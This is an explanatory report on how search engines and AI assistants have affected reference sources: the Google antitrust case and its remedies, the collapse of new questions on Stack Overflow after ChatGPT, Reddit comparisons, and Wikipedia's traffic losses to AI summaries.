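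Large research libraries are also unusual among academic libraries. Applegate's *Whose Decline?* compared American academic libraries in 2002 and 2004 and found that questions per student fell overall, but that librarians at universities whose highest degrees are mainly master's were each answering more questions. Visits to all American academic libraries rose from 927 million in 1994 to 1.05 billion in 2008, according to ALA's *Academic libraries in the United States Statistical trends*. However, ARL's *Research Library Trends* (2012) shows that reference questions and loans at the large research libraries were still declining in 2011.

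### Telephone directories and encyclopedias

American phone companies used to deliver a free directory of residents' numbers to every home, often because state regulators required it. In 2010 Verizon got permission to stop automatic delivery in New York. A Gallup survey for Verizon's directory publisher had found that the share of households relying on the residential listings fell from 25% in 2005 to 11% in 2008.

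Mobile phones probably did more than search engines to end these directories. Mobile numbers were not in the phone book, people stored their friends' numbers in their phones, and by 2010 just over a quarter of American homes had no landline. Web search was a poor replacement, since searching for a private person's name rarely produces a number. Directory assistance from operators has shrunk too. AT&T ended it for its mobile customers in 2021 and for its digital landline customers at the start of 2023.

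The case for blaming search engines is stronger for business directories such as the Yellow Pages. Directories earned their money from advertisers who wanted to reach people looking for a service such as plumbing, and search engines could sell advertisers the same audience along with a record of who clicked. In Britain, Yell printed the last Yellow Pages in January 2019. In the US, two of the largest directory publishers went bankrupt in 2009, though heavy debts and the recession also contributed.

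Printed encyclopedias were in decline before web search existed. Encyclopaedia Britannica sold more than 100,000 sets in the United States in 1990, but sales had fallen by more than half by 1996. Microsoft released its Encarta encyclopedia on CD-ROM in 1993, and many families got a copy with their computer. Parents who would once have bought a set of books to help with homework could now buy a computer instead.

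Britannica announced in 2012 that it would stop printing its encyclopedia. It had printed 12,000 sets of the last edition and sold about 8,000, and print brought in less than 1% of its revenue. By then most people looked things up on Wikipedia, usually through Google. Home computers had already badly damaged sales of the printed encyclopedia, and the web ended them. Microsoft closed its digital encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009.

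### Lists of websites made by hand

Search engines most clearly caused the decline of alternatives that did the same job, such as web directories. Yahoo began in 1994 as a list of websites that its two founders sorted by subject, and its staff later expanded it into a large directory. In 1998 volunteers started a similar project, the Open Directory, usually called DMOZ. Someone interested in beekeeping could work down through the categories to a page of beekeeping sites that editors had looked at and described.

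Directory editors couldn't keep up with the web. DMOZ listed about 3.9 million sites when it closed in 2017, whereas Google had reported in 2008 that it had found a trillion distinct web addresses. A site can contain thousands of pages, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a directory of sites couldn't lead readers to the one page that explained a particular error message. Yahoo made Google's results its main search results in 2002 and closed its own directory in 2014.

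At first, search engines made the directories more valuable. Google ran its own copy of DMOZ from 2000 to 2011, and many site owners wanted a directory listing because they expected the link to improve their search ranking. This motive probably did the directories some harm, because links added to raise a site's ranking are less useful to readers.

The decline of web directories was a small loss for most people. A directory shows what there is, which helps people who don't know what to ask for, while a search engine needs a query. Some DMOZ editors continue the work at a successor called Curlie, so the few people who want a directory can still use one.

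### How search itself became hard to leave

In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results, even though anyone can switch search engines by typing a different address. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) sets out his findings. The department, which won the case, chose the findings that help it, but it points out that Google's appeal leaves many of them unchallenged.

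Google handled about 80% of American queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%. Most people use whichever engine their phone or browser came with, and many don't know there is a default or that they can change it. Google paid Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies a share of its advertising revenue to be the exclusive default. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined. About half of American queries came through the defaults these contracts covered, and another 20% came from people who had downloaded Google's Chrome browser themselves.

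The defaults also brought in data about users' behavior, which search engines learn from. A search engine records which result people click, how long they stay on the results page and whether they return to it after clicking. An engine with more queries can therefore rank pages better, which attracts more users and more advertising. The extra revenue pays for the next round of defaults. Mehta found that Google had used 13 months of user data to train one part of its ranking system, and that Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

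The advantage is greatest for rare queries, because even the smaller engine gets enough clicks on common ones such as "weather". Suppose that Google gets 900 million queries a day and a rival gets 60 million, and that one query in 100 million is about a particular obscure illness. In a month, Google gets 270 queries about the illness and the rival gets 18, which is too few to tell reliably whether the third result is better than the first.

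High fixed costs made it worse. As with the map publisher, a search engine has to pay for its index however few people use it. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised the money and built an index that could answer 60% of queries, but it closed within four years. Mehta attributed this partly to its lack of access to defaults, though it was probably also hard to persuade people to pay for something they could get free. Google's payments to Apple, which were $20 billion in 2022, also discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

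Google says it won "fair and square". According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, the company argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most. Vaheesan (2026), a critic of the company, agrees in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that it first captured the market by making a better product. Mehta accepted that the contracts were not the only reason Google kept its monopoly, but found that they contributed significantly.

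In an experiment published in 2025, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues made people who used Google on a desktop computer choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third chose to keep it afterwards. When they switched people's default to Bing, many never switched back. So people prefer Google partly because they haven't tried anything else recently.

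The same economists estimated from Bing's own records that giving Microsoft Google's click data would improve Bing's results only slightly. This seems at odds with the weight the court put on data. Both could be right if extra data helps less and less as an engine grows, since Bing is already large. Mehta found that even a small amount of data can meaningfully improve an engine that has little.

### What the court ordered

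Mehta issued his decision on remedies in September 2025 and the final judgment on 5 December. Google may still pay to be the default, but distributors must be able to change the default every year and to choose different ones for different versions or browsing modes. Google must also give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of certain data from its index, along with some of its user data. For five years it must supply them with search results and text advertisements, which they can show as their own while they build a search engine. In the first year, they can use Google's results for at most 40% of their queries, and the limit then falls to give them a reason to finish building their own.

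The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome, to require a screen where users choose a search engine, or to ban payments for defaults altogether. He acknowledged that without a ban, distributors would tend to stay with Google because it can pay more. But he worried that a ban would harm companies that rely on the payments.

AI companies can also qualify as competitors. The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that chatbots had become a serious threat to search engines since the trial on liability, and that it wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance into the new market. It named OpenAI among the companies that should easily qualify.

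Almost none of this had reached rivals by the summer of 2026. In May, Mehta refused to pause the data-sharing during Google's appeal, because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that the two sides were still negotiating the details in August.

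Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. The government has cross-appealed for a payment ban but no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had not scheduled one when the government filed its final brief on 21 October. In late September, Google also asked an EU court to suspend orders to share search data with OpenAI and rival search engines, citing privacy, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

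Vaheesan thinks that the American remedies leave Google with its most dangerous weapons. Sharma (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that they could succeed even if Google remains the leading search engine. The remedies are meant to make it easier to replace one search engine with another or with a chatbot. They were not intended to help reference desks or directories, and they do not.

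### The condition of the pages search leads to

Web search depends on pages staying online, and many disappear. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, sampled web pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and tried to open them. A quarter of all the pages were gone. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and already 8% for pages from 2023.

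A loss of 38% over ten years works out at a little under 5% a year if the rate is steady. The figure for 2023 suggests that pages disappear faster at first, perhaps because many are only meant to be temporary. Usually the website had survived and only the page had gone. Links break as a result. *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) also reports that 21% of government pages and 23% of news pages had at least one broken link, and that 54% of Wikipedia articles had a dead link among their references.

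These figures could overstate or understate the loss. A page that has moved to a new address without a redirect looks lost, and many lost pages survive in the Internet Archive. But a page that still opens may have completely different text from before. There is little reason to blame search engines, since site owners delete pages to save money or when they redesign a site. If anything, visitors from search give owners a reason to keep a page. Google did remove one fallback, though, when it stopped offering saved copies of pages in its results in early 2024. Later that year it started linking to the Internet Archive instead.

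Search engines have more to do with another problem, pages written mainly to rank well. Ranking first is worth money, so publishers study what ranks well and produce it in bulk. In 2011, Google responded to growing complaints about such "content farms" with a ranking change that noticeably affected about 12% of American queries.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues in Germany, followed 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys something, but most reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised for search engines and to have simpler, more repetitive text. Google's updates temporarily reduced spam, and its results improved somewhat over the year.

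Despite its title, the study can't show a long decline, because it has no results from ten years earlier for comparison. Product reviews are also close to the worst case for spam, since their readers are about to spend money. Searches for a theorem or a bus timetable attract far fewer spammers.

### Sending readers to a source and answering in its place

Search engines also helped create many of the alternatives people now worry about losing. The programmers' site Stack Overflow opened in 2008, and the next year its co-founder Jeff Atwood wrote that over 80% of its traffic came from search engines, almost all of it from Google. Few people would have gone directly to a new forum to check whether someone else had had the same problem. Wikipedia, which started in 2001 without an advertising budget, found most of its readers the same way. Small sites gain the most from search because people already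 know how to find the large ones.

In December 2014, Google closed its Spanish news service over a law that made such services pay publishers. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal compared people who had used the service with similar people who hadn't. After the closure, the former users viewed about 10% fewer pages on news publishers' sites. Small publishers accounted for the loss, and large ones saw no significant change. On balance, the service had been sending readers to publishers, although publishers had complained that people would read only its headlines and short extracts.

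Search engines and these sites benefit each other. In a 2017 study, Connor McMahon, Isaac Johnson and Brent Hecht secretly removed Wikipedia from people's Google results. The participants clicked on results significantly less often, and Wikipedia lost readers. Mehta also found that users of specialised sites such as Expedia search more on Google.

All of this depends on search engines sending people to other sites. A tool that refers users to a source brings it visitors, who may see an advertisement, donate, correct a mistake or answer someone else's question. If a tool instead uses the source's text to answer the user directly, the source doesn't get that visitor. The user also misses seeing who wrote the page and when, and gets less practice in judging whether to believe it.

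In a hypothetical example, a forum gets 100,000 visitors a month from a search engine, and one in 1,000 of them answers a question, producing 100 new answers a month. If the search engine starts answering 60% of those searches itself, the forum gets 40,000 visitors and, at the same rate, 40 new answers. Readers would notice little at first because the old answers would still be there. The fall in new answers could be smaller, because people who like answering questions may visit anyway, or larger, if regulars leave when the forum goes quiet.

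Most tools both refer people to sources and answer some questions themselves. Google has long shown the weather, sums and sports results without a click, and few people think the loss to weather sites is serious. The fact boxes beside its results, many of them drawn from Wikipedia, go further, and McMahon, Johnson and Hecht found that they significantly reduced visits to Wikipedia. AI Overviews do the same for a much wider range of questions. An assistant that lists its sources still refers people to them in principle, but the sources benefit only if people click.

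## Question-and-answer forums after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow got most of its readers from search engines, and a small share of those readers answered questions. Because it publishes its records, it is the best-documented alternative to AI assistants that has lost users since they arrived. The site belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question sites on subjects from Ubuntu to English usage. Anyone can ask a question, and other users answer it and vote on the answers. Good answers earn their writers reputation points. People with enough points can edit, close or delete what others have posted, and users elect moderators (Wu, Ajmani et al., 2025, *AI Didn't Start the Fire*). Volunteers do nearly all of this work, but a company owns and funds the site.

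### The fall in new questions

Anyone can count the site's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. The table compares a count from early August 2026, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), with one from late October, reported in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Month | Questions, counted in August 2026 | Questions, counted in October 2026 |
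|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's launch) | not given | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | incomplete | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |
| 1–24 October 2026 | – | 808 |

At the rate of its first 24 days, October would end with about 1,040 questions.

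The counts depend on the date of the query partly because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, and users and moderators keep deleting them for months. The count for July 2026 was 1,442 in early August, 1,304 by mid-August according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), and 1,175 in October. But deletion can't explain why the counts for December 2025 and June 2026 were higher in October than in August. Moderators may have restored some posts, or one of the accounts may contain a copying error.

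This makes small changes in recent months unreliable. PPC Land reported a 34% rise from June to July 2026, while the October count shows a 31% fall between the same two months. The long decline is not in doubt, and the true fall since 2014 is probably a little steeper than the 99.5% in the October column, because older questions have had more time to disappear.

These figures cover only new questions. The archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers is still online, and people can read it without posting.

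### How much of the fall AI explains

The number of questions had been falling for years before ChatGPT. Based on the October figures, it fell by an average of about 7% a year from March 2014 to November 2022, then by about 71% a year to September 2026. If the earlier rate of decline had continued, the site would now receive about 82,000 questions a month.

That projection is generous, because the decline was already speeding up. Annual questions fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, about 15% a year, though the pandemic had raised the 2020 figure. Even at that rate, the site would get about 58,000 questions a month, so the earlier trend can explain a substantial loss but not a fall to under a thousand.

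The decline steepened as more programmers started using AI tools. The annual totals below come from PPC Land, and the shares of developers using the tools come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which summarises the company's yearly survey.

| Year | New questions | Change on the year before | Developers using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | | not asked |
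| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% | 44% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% | 62% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% | 79% |

Two trends can move together without one causing the other, and a forum that loses answerers may shrink faster for that reason alone. Comparing the forum with other sites gives better evidence.

In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, in countries where OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT. The others were Mathematics and MathOverflow, because the free ChatGPT of early 2023 was poor at mathematics. (Models have improved so much at mathematics since then that these two would no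 longer make a good comparison.)

Their model gives each site its own starting level and its own straight-line trend, and allows for weeks that were busy or quiet on all five sites at once. It then estimates how far Stack Overflow departed from that pattern after ChatGPT's launch. The estimate was −0.17 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a fall of

1 − e^(−0.17) = 15.6%

in weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together. The standard error implies a range from about 5% to 25%. For questions alone, the fall was about 12% and not significant at the usual 5% level.

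Later summaries of this work usually give the fall as 25%. The 15.6% is an average over roughly the first six months, during which the effect grew before levelling off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. The headline figure in the 2024 *PNAS Nexus* version is a fall of 25% within six months. The increase therefore probably reflects a change in emphasis from the average to the end of the period, rather than a new effect.

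The estimate could be too low, because some people in Russia and China use VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and their sites would then have lost posts too. It could also be too high, because anything else that reduced posts only on Stack Overflow in those months would be counted as an effect of ChatGPT. With one affected site and four comparison sites, a single unrelated event could change the estimate a good deal.

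Other estimates vary widely, and Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) review them in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. Xue and colleagues reported a 2.6% fall on Stack Overflow in a 2023 conference paper, *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer*. Their 2026 journal version reports an average fall of 14%, rising to 27.9% over time. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity on Stack Overflow fell, particularly among new users, but that Reddit's communities for software developers did not decline. They compared each Reddit community with itself a year earlier, so any longer trend could distort their result.

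The strongest evidence that AI caused the fall may be that the fall varied by programming language. An assistant should be most useful for popular languages, because it was trained on more text about them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the largest relative falls in widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript. The number of questions about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, rose slightly, probably because more people were working on AI.

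*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much the same over three years and 30 programming languages. Questions generally fell fastest for the languages that had the most before ChatGPT, although this accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between languages. Unfriendly moderation alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since it would have put off people asking about Fortran as well as Python. It could still have contributed if moderators were harsher on popular topics, where a new question is more likely to duplicate an old one.

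### Closed questions and the moderators' strike

Plenty of evidence also supports blaming the site itself. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the decline from around 2014. Huxiu links it to stricter moderation that began the same year. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, of which 49% ran into an obstacle, such as closure, an unexplained negative score or no reply, though some may have gone unanswered because nobody knew the answer. The company acknowledged the problem in April 2018 in a blog post by Jay Hanlon titled *Stack Overflow isn't very welcoming. It's time for that to change*.

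Around 2020, many programmers also joined groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was much more relaxed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*. Others preferred video tutorials. People also need to ask fewer new questions each year as a successful archive grows, because more of them find that somebody has already asked theirs. Some of the decline in new questions on Stack Overflow before 2022 may therefore have been a result of the site's success.

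The volunteers' own quarrel with the company became public in 2023. Wu and colleagues studied it through 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and 14 interviews. They trace the distrust to 2019, when the company dismissed a well-known moderator called Monica without warning or a clear reason, and several other moderators resigned in protest.

After ChatGPT's launch, moderators saw a flood of poor answers written by AI and banned them. On 29 May 2023 the company privately asked moderators to stop flagging such content, and the policy it published the next day conflicted with what it had told them. Moderators organised on a private Discord server and called a strike in early June. On 7 June the chief executive pushed to shut down the "data dump", a free public copy of everything on the sites. Moderators and many users stopped their volunteer work, and spam piled up. The strike ended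 in early August.

Wu and colleagues conclude that AI set off the strike but was not its only cause. A former moderator told them that the same problem in 2015 would probably not have led to a strike, because people still trusted the company then. They recruited interviewees partly through a Discord server that strikers had set up, and only 14 of the 195 people they approached took part, so aggrieved people are probably overrepresented in their sample. But moderators made much the same argument publicly at the time, writing that they did not hate AI in general and objected to the company changing policy without consulting them.

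The strike can't account for much of the fall in questions. Activity had dropped by about a quarter relative to the comparison sites by the end of April, a month before the dispute over AI policy began. Questions then halved in 2024, after the strike had ended. The conflict may have hurt the supply of answers more. Some contributors moved to smaller rivals such as Codidact and TopAnswers, and others copied the archive to keep it available elsewhere.

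The older causes also strengthen the effect of AI. Someone whose last question on Stack Overflow received a negative score has a stronger reason to try a chatbot, and a forum with a warmer reputation might have lost fewer people to chatbots, so no calculation can divide the decline neatly between AI and moderation. Still, moderation alone had never produced anything like the falls of 2023 to 2025, and there is no sign that it became dramatically harsher in those years.

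### Reddit

If people simply asked assistants instead of strangers, the number of questions should have fallen on other sites too. Reddit is a good place to check because it hosts thousands of separate communities on one platform. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities where people ask for information, such as those for legal advice, personal finance and technical support, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants. Hobbyists mostly post photographs, projects and general chat rather than questions a chatbot could answer.

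In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, December 2022 to May 2023, posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so it excludes most of the declines that other researchers have reported on either site, such as the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn (2025) found in 17 advice communities on Reddit.

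Ibrahim and Zaki then ran the same calculation for 66 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had launched on each of them. Since nothing happened on these placebo dates, the estimates should be close to zero. On average they were for the informational communities, but not for six communities that answer idle questions, such as one where people ask for simple explanations. Posts in those six fell 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's launch, but the average at the placebo dates was almost the same, a fall of about 18% a year. These communities had been shrinking at that rate since at least 2017, so the fall after the launch is not strong evidence that people were asking a chatbot instead.

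Simple before-and-after comparisons can be seriously misleading, because different kinds of community on Reddit were already drifting apart by up to 0.3 a year on the logarithmic scale, enough for one to lose about 26% relative to another without any new technology. But Stack Overflow's questions have fallen by about 1.2 a year on the same scale since the launch. Drift could account for the early estimates of 14% or 25%, but a fall of 99% in under four years is far larger than any drift in the Reddit data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also allowed each site its own trend, which removes steady drift.

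The Reddit result has several limits:

- The first six months came early in ChatGPT's spread. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25 and found a 24% rise in informational posts. But Google had struck a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI Overviews in the meantime, so they don't credit the rise to ChatGPT. Another study they cite estimates that AI Overviews raised comments in affected Reddit communities by 12% but had no detectable effect on posts.
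- The bound of 3.4% may be a little too confident. At the placebo dates, the method gave anything from a fall of 12% to a rise of 10% when the true effect was zero. If one used the spread of those results as the margin of error, the study could rule out only declines larger than about 7%. Ibrahim and Zaki advise against using it that way because the periods overlap, and they find better agreement when they use just five dates a year apart.
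- The 26 communities are an average of very different subjects. Only a few of them concern programming, so a sharp fall there could disappear in the total.
- The study counts posts and not people. Steady totals could hide a change in who was asking.

Posts by bots or people pasting AI text could also have hidden a fall in the totals. Ibrahim and Zaki tested this by scoring 274,411 posts with software that detects machine-written text. They estimate that AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. Hiding an 8.3% fall would have taken an extra rise of about 5 points, which is within the margin of error for the models that are harder to detect. They found no extra rise in AI-written comments, but their software could not recognise comments from two of the four models they tried, so it could have missed many.

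Reddit and Stack Overflow may have fared differently because people use them for different reasons. Burtch and colleagues argue that people come to some communities for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot can't easily replace. Stack Overflow discouraged small talk and wanted each question to have a clear, reusable answer, which is what an assistant supplies. Its strict rules also gave people who weren't sure their question would be accepted a reason to ask a chatbot first. If this is right, assistants endanger forums used mainly for reference more than forums people join for the community.

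### Which questions disappeared

People no longer ask many easy questions on Stack Overflow. Han and colleagues took a random sample of 30 Python questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and had an AI model label each as basic, intermediate or advanced. Four people had labelled 324 questions by hand, and the team checked the model against the 124 on which all four agreed. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its launch, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

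A second AI model gave similar results when used as the judge. So did a measure that needs no judge, the number of branches and loops in the code people posted, which ended up about 5% above its earlier trend across 13 languages. This modest rise suggests that difficulty may have changed less than the labels imply. There was no comparable change in topics between 2019 and 2022.

These are shares of a shrinking total, so the higher share of advanced questions doesn't mean that people ask more of them than before. If the Python figures applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,400 in November 2022 (15% of 109,120) to about 2,200 in December 2025 (54% of 4,166). On this rough calculation, advanced questions fell by 86% and basic ones, which declined first, by 99%.

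The early data didn't suggest that people were taking only trivial questions elsewhere. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that new posts got about as many upvotes and downvotes in the first months after ChatGPT as before. If assistants had removed only the poor questions, the average score should have risen. This fits with Han and colleagues' results, because votes measure how much readers value a post, not how hard it is.

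### Experts and newcomers

A forum also depends on which contributors stay. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study in which Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations began to withdraw at an accelerating rate. Huxiu's account attributes this to AI-written content, which makes experts' effort harder for readers to recognise. Earlier work cited by Wu and colleagues also found large falls in the number and quality of answers, particularly among heavy users.

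Several of Wu and colleagues' interviewees said they wrote good answers because so many people would find them through search engines. People have less reason to write an answer that nobody will find on Google. Experts may also have left because there were fewer questions to answer, or because of the conflict with the company. Ching's result shows that experts are leaving faster, but separating AI's effect from these other reasons would require a comparison with experts on forums that had neither problem.

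SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study with a different finding about regulars. Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University examined seven Stack Exchange communities. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half following ChatGPT's launch, while the core of committed regulars barely changed.

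Du and colleagues interpret this as a break in the usual route to expertise, in which a beginner asks something simple, returns with a harder question, and after some months answers someone else's. Someone who takes the simple question to a chatbot never starts on that route. But the share of newcomers who stay could also fall without anyone changing their habits after joining. If beginners now go to ChatGPT, a larger share of those who join may be experienced people with one unusual problem who were never going to stay.

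A forum's core of regulars can also look stable early in a long decline. A hypothetical forum with 500 regulars stays the same size if 20% of them leave each year and 100 newcomers replace them. If only 50 newcomers a year become regulars, the forum has 450 regulars after one year, 410 after two and 378 after three, and eventually levels off at about 250. The loss in the first year is only 10%, which is easy to overlook.

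Ching and Du's results need not conflict. Stack Overflow had a strike, and it had a larger fall in questions and many more regulars than most of the network's sites. Ching and Du may also have counted different people, since someone who earned a high reputation years ago may no longer be part of the active core. If both results are right, Stack Overflow is losing its top contributors, while similar sites are losing the people who would replace theirs.

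### The company's reply

In late October 2026 the count of under 1,000 questions reached the front pages of technology forums, and on 29 October the company responded with a post titled *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice-president for community argues that predictions of the site's death mistake a change in how people get knowledge for the disappearance of the knowledge itself. In the company's latest survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. The post adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and coming to the site to check AI answers. It also mentions the company's other businesses, including a product that manages knowledge inside firms, licensing to AI developers and a new exchange for AI agents.

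The post is right that the archive survives and that many people find its contents through other tools. Its claim about advanced questions is weaker. Individual developers may well ask harder questions than they did, but the site almost certainly receives far fewer hard questions than it used to. The survey also likely understates how many people have stopped visiting the site, because they are less likely to hear about the survey. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports more than 30,000 responses, compared with more than 49,000 in 2025.

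The company also points out that the public site is only one part of its business, so the company's survival is weak evidence that the site will recover. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says "Stack is far from dead" and describes a business fundamentally different from the one developers used a decade ago. Many developers in the same article think of the site mainly as an archive. Prosus, the investment group that paid $1.8 billion for the company in 2021, could earn a good return from selling software to businesses while almost nobody posts a new question, but that would not help programmers who want to ask each other questions in public.

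### What people gain by asking a machine

Most people who now ask an assistant instead of a forum are probably glad to. Cornelißen describes the change as progress for the individual, who gets an answer in seconds without anyone closing the question as a duplicate. Beginners gain most, because they were the most likely to break a rule they didn't know about. About half of the new users in the research that PPC Land cites ran into an obstacle, so for many the choice was between a chatbot's answer and none. An assistant will also explain the same point repeatedly, which few volunteers would do.

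Stack Overflow's rules were designed mainly for readers, who far outnumbered the people asking questions. Closing duplicates made the archive easier to search, and strict standards kept out clutter, but askers faced rejection and delay. An assistant instead serves the person asking and leaves nothing for others to read.

In Cornelißen's example, someone with a fault could find a two-year-old thread about it, with its date, its objections and perhaps a comment that the solution stopped working in version 3. An assistant's answer stays in one person's chat history, so five people on a team may now ask the same question separately and get five slightly different answers.

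How much is lost when people ask an assistant instead of a public forum depends on the question. When the thousandth beginner asks how to end a loop, later readers lose almost nothing if the exchange is private, and the beginner gets patient help. But when someone is the first to hit a fault in newly released software, a public question could save hundreds of others the same search. Asking an assistant is just as quick and private for that person as for the beginner, and nothing encourages them to post the answer once they have it.

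## Encyclopedias, publishers and software documentation when assistants do the reading

When programmers ask an assistant instead of Stack Overflow, fewer questions appear on the site. The loss to an encyclopedia or a software manual can be harder to see. Assistants constantly use text from these sources, which they either learned in training or fetch while answering. More people than ever may benefit from the text while fewer visit the site that publishes it.

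Like forums, these sites depend on a small share of their visitors doing more than reading. A news site needs a few to subscribe, a software company may need a few to buy a product that its free manual promotes, and Wikipedia needs some to donate or become editors.

Suppose a site about houseplants gets 200,000 visits a month and earns $10 in advertising per thousand visits. Assistants then start using its pages to answer 200,000 questions a month, and visits fall to 120,000. People now use the site's information 60% more often, directly or through an assistant, but its income has dropped from $2,000 a month to $1,200.

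Advertising income falls as soon as visitors stop coming. A publisher's subscription income may take a year to fall, because existing subscribers keep paying. If fewer new editors join an encyclopedia, the shortage may not become noticeable for several years.

### Wikipedia's readers

People have viewed Wikipedia articles 1.9 trillion times in the past decade, or about 508 million times a day, according to Pew Research Center. Web crawlers, AI bots and other software added more than 88 billion views in 2025 alone. If people kept reading at the ten-year average, bots made up about a third of all views that year. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots produced about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request many obscure pages that its local servers don't keep ready.

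In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human views of Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed chatbots trained on its articles and search engines that summarise them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The Foundation had just tightened its bot detection after noticing bots that passed as human readers. If similar bots remain in the 2024 figures, the true fall is smaller.

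DataReportal's *Digital 2025* cites estimates by Similarweb, an outside analytics company, that monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 22.7%, or 1.16 billion, between March 2022 and March 2025. ChatGPT launched eight months into that period, and 36 of the 50 information sites in the comparison also lost visits, so AI is probably one cause among several.

The best attempt to isolate one cause is a study of Google's AI Overviews. Google made them a default part of search in the United States in May 2024, but only began to do the same in the European Union in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to compare English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the other two editions live mostly in Europe. The table shows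 average monthly visits from search engines per article for the 499,927 articles in the German comparison.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles get almost seven times as many search visits, so the comparison has to use proportions. The German articles kept 89.2% of their earlier visits and the English ones kept 84.3%:

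0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945.

English articles therefore had about 5.5% fewer search visits than if they had followed the German ones. The standard error implies a range of about 3% to 8%. The French comparison gives a fall of 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that the average of the two equals about 100 million lost visits a month.

The effect on people who saw the Overviews must have been larger. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by about 13%. But Google extended the feature to other countries during the second half of 2024, so some of the lost visits were probably from readers there.

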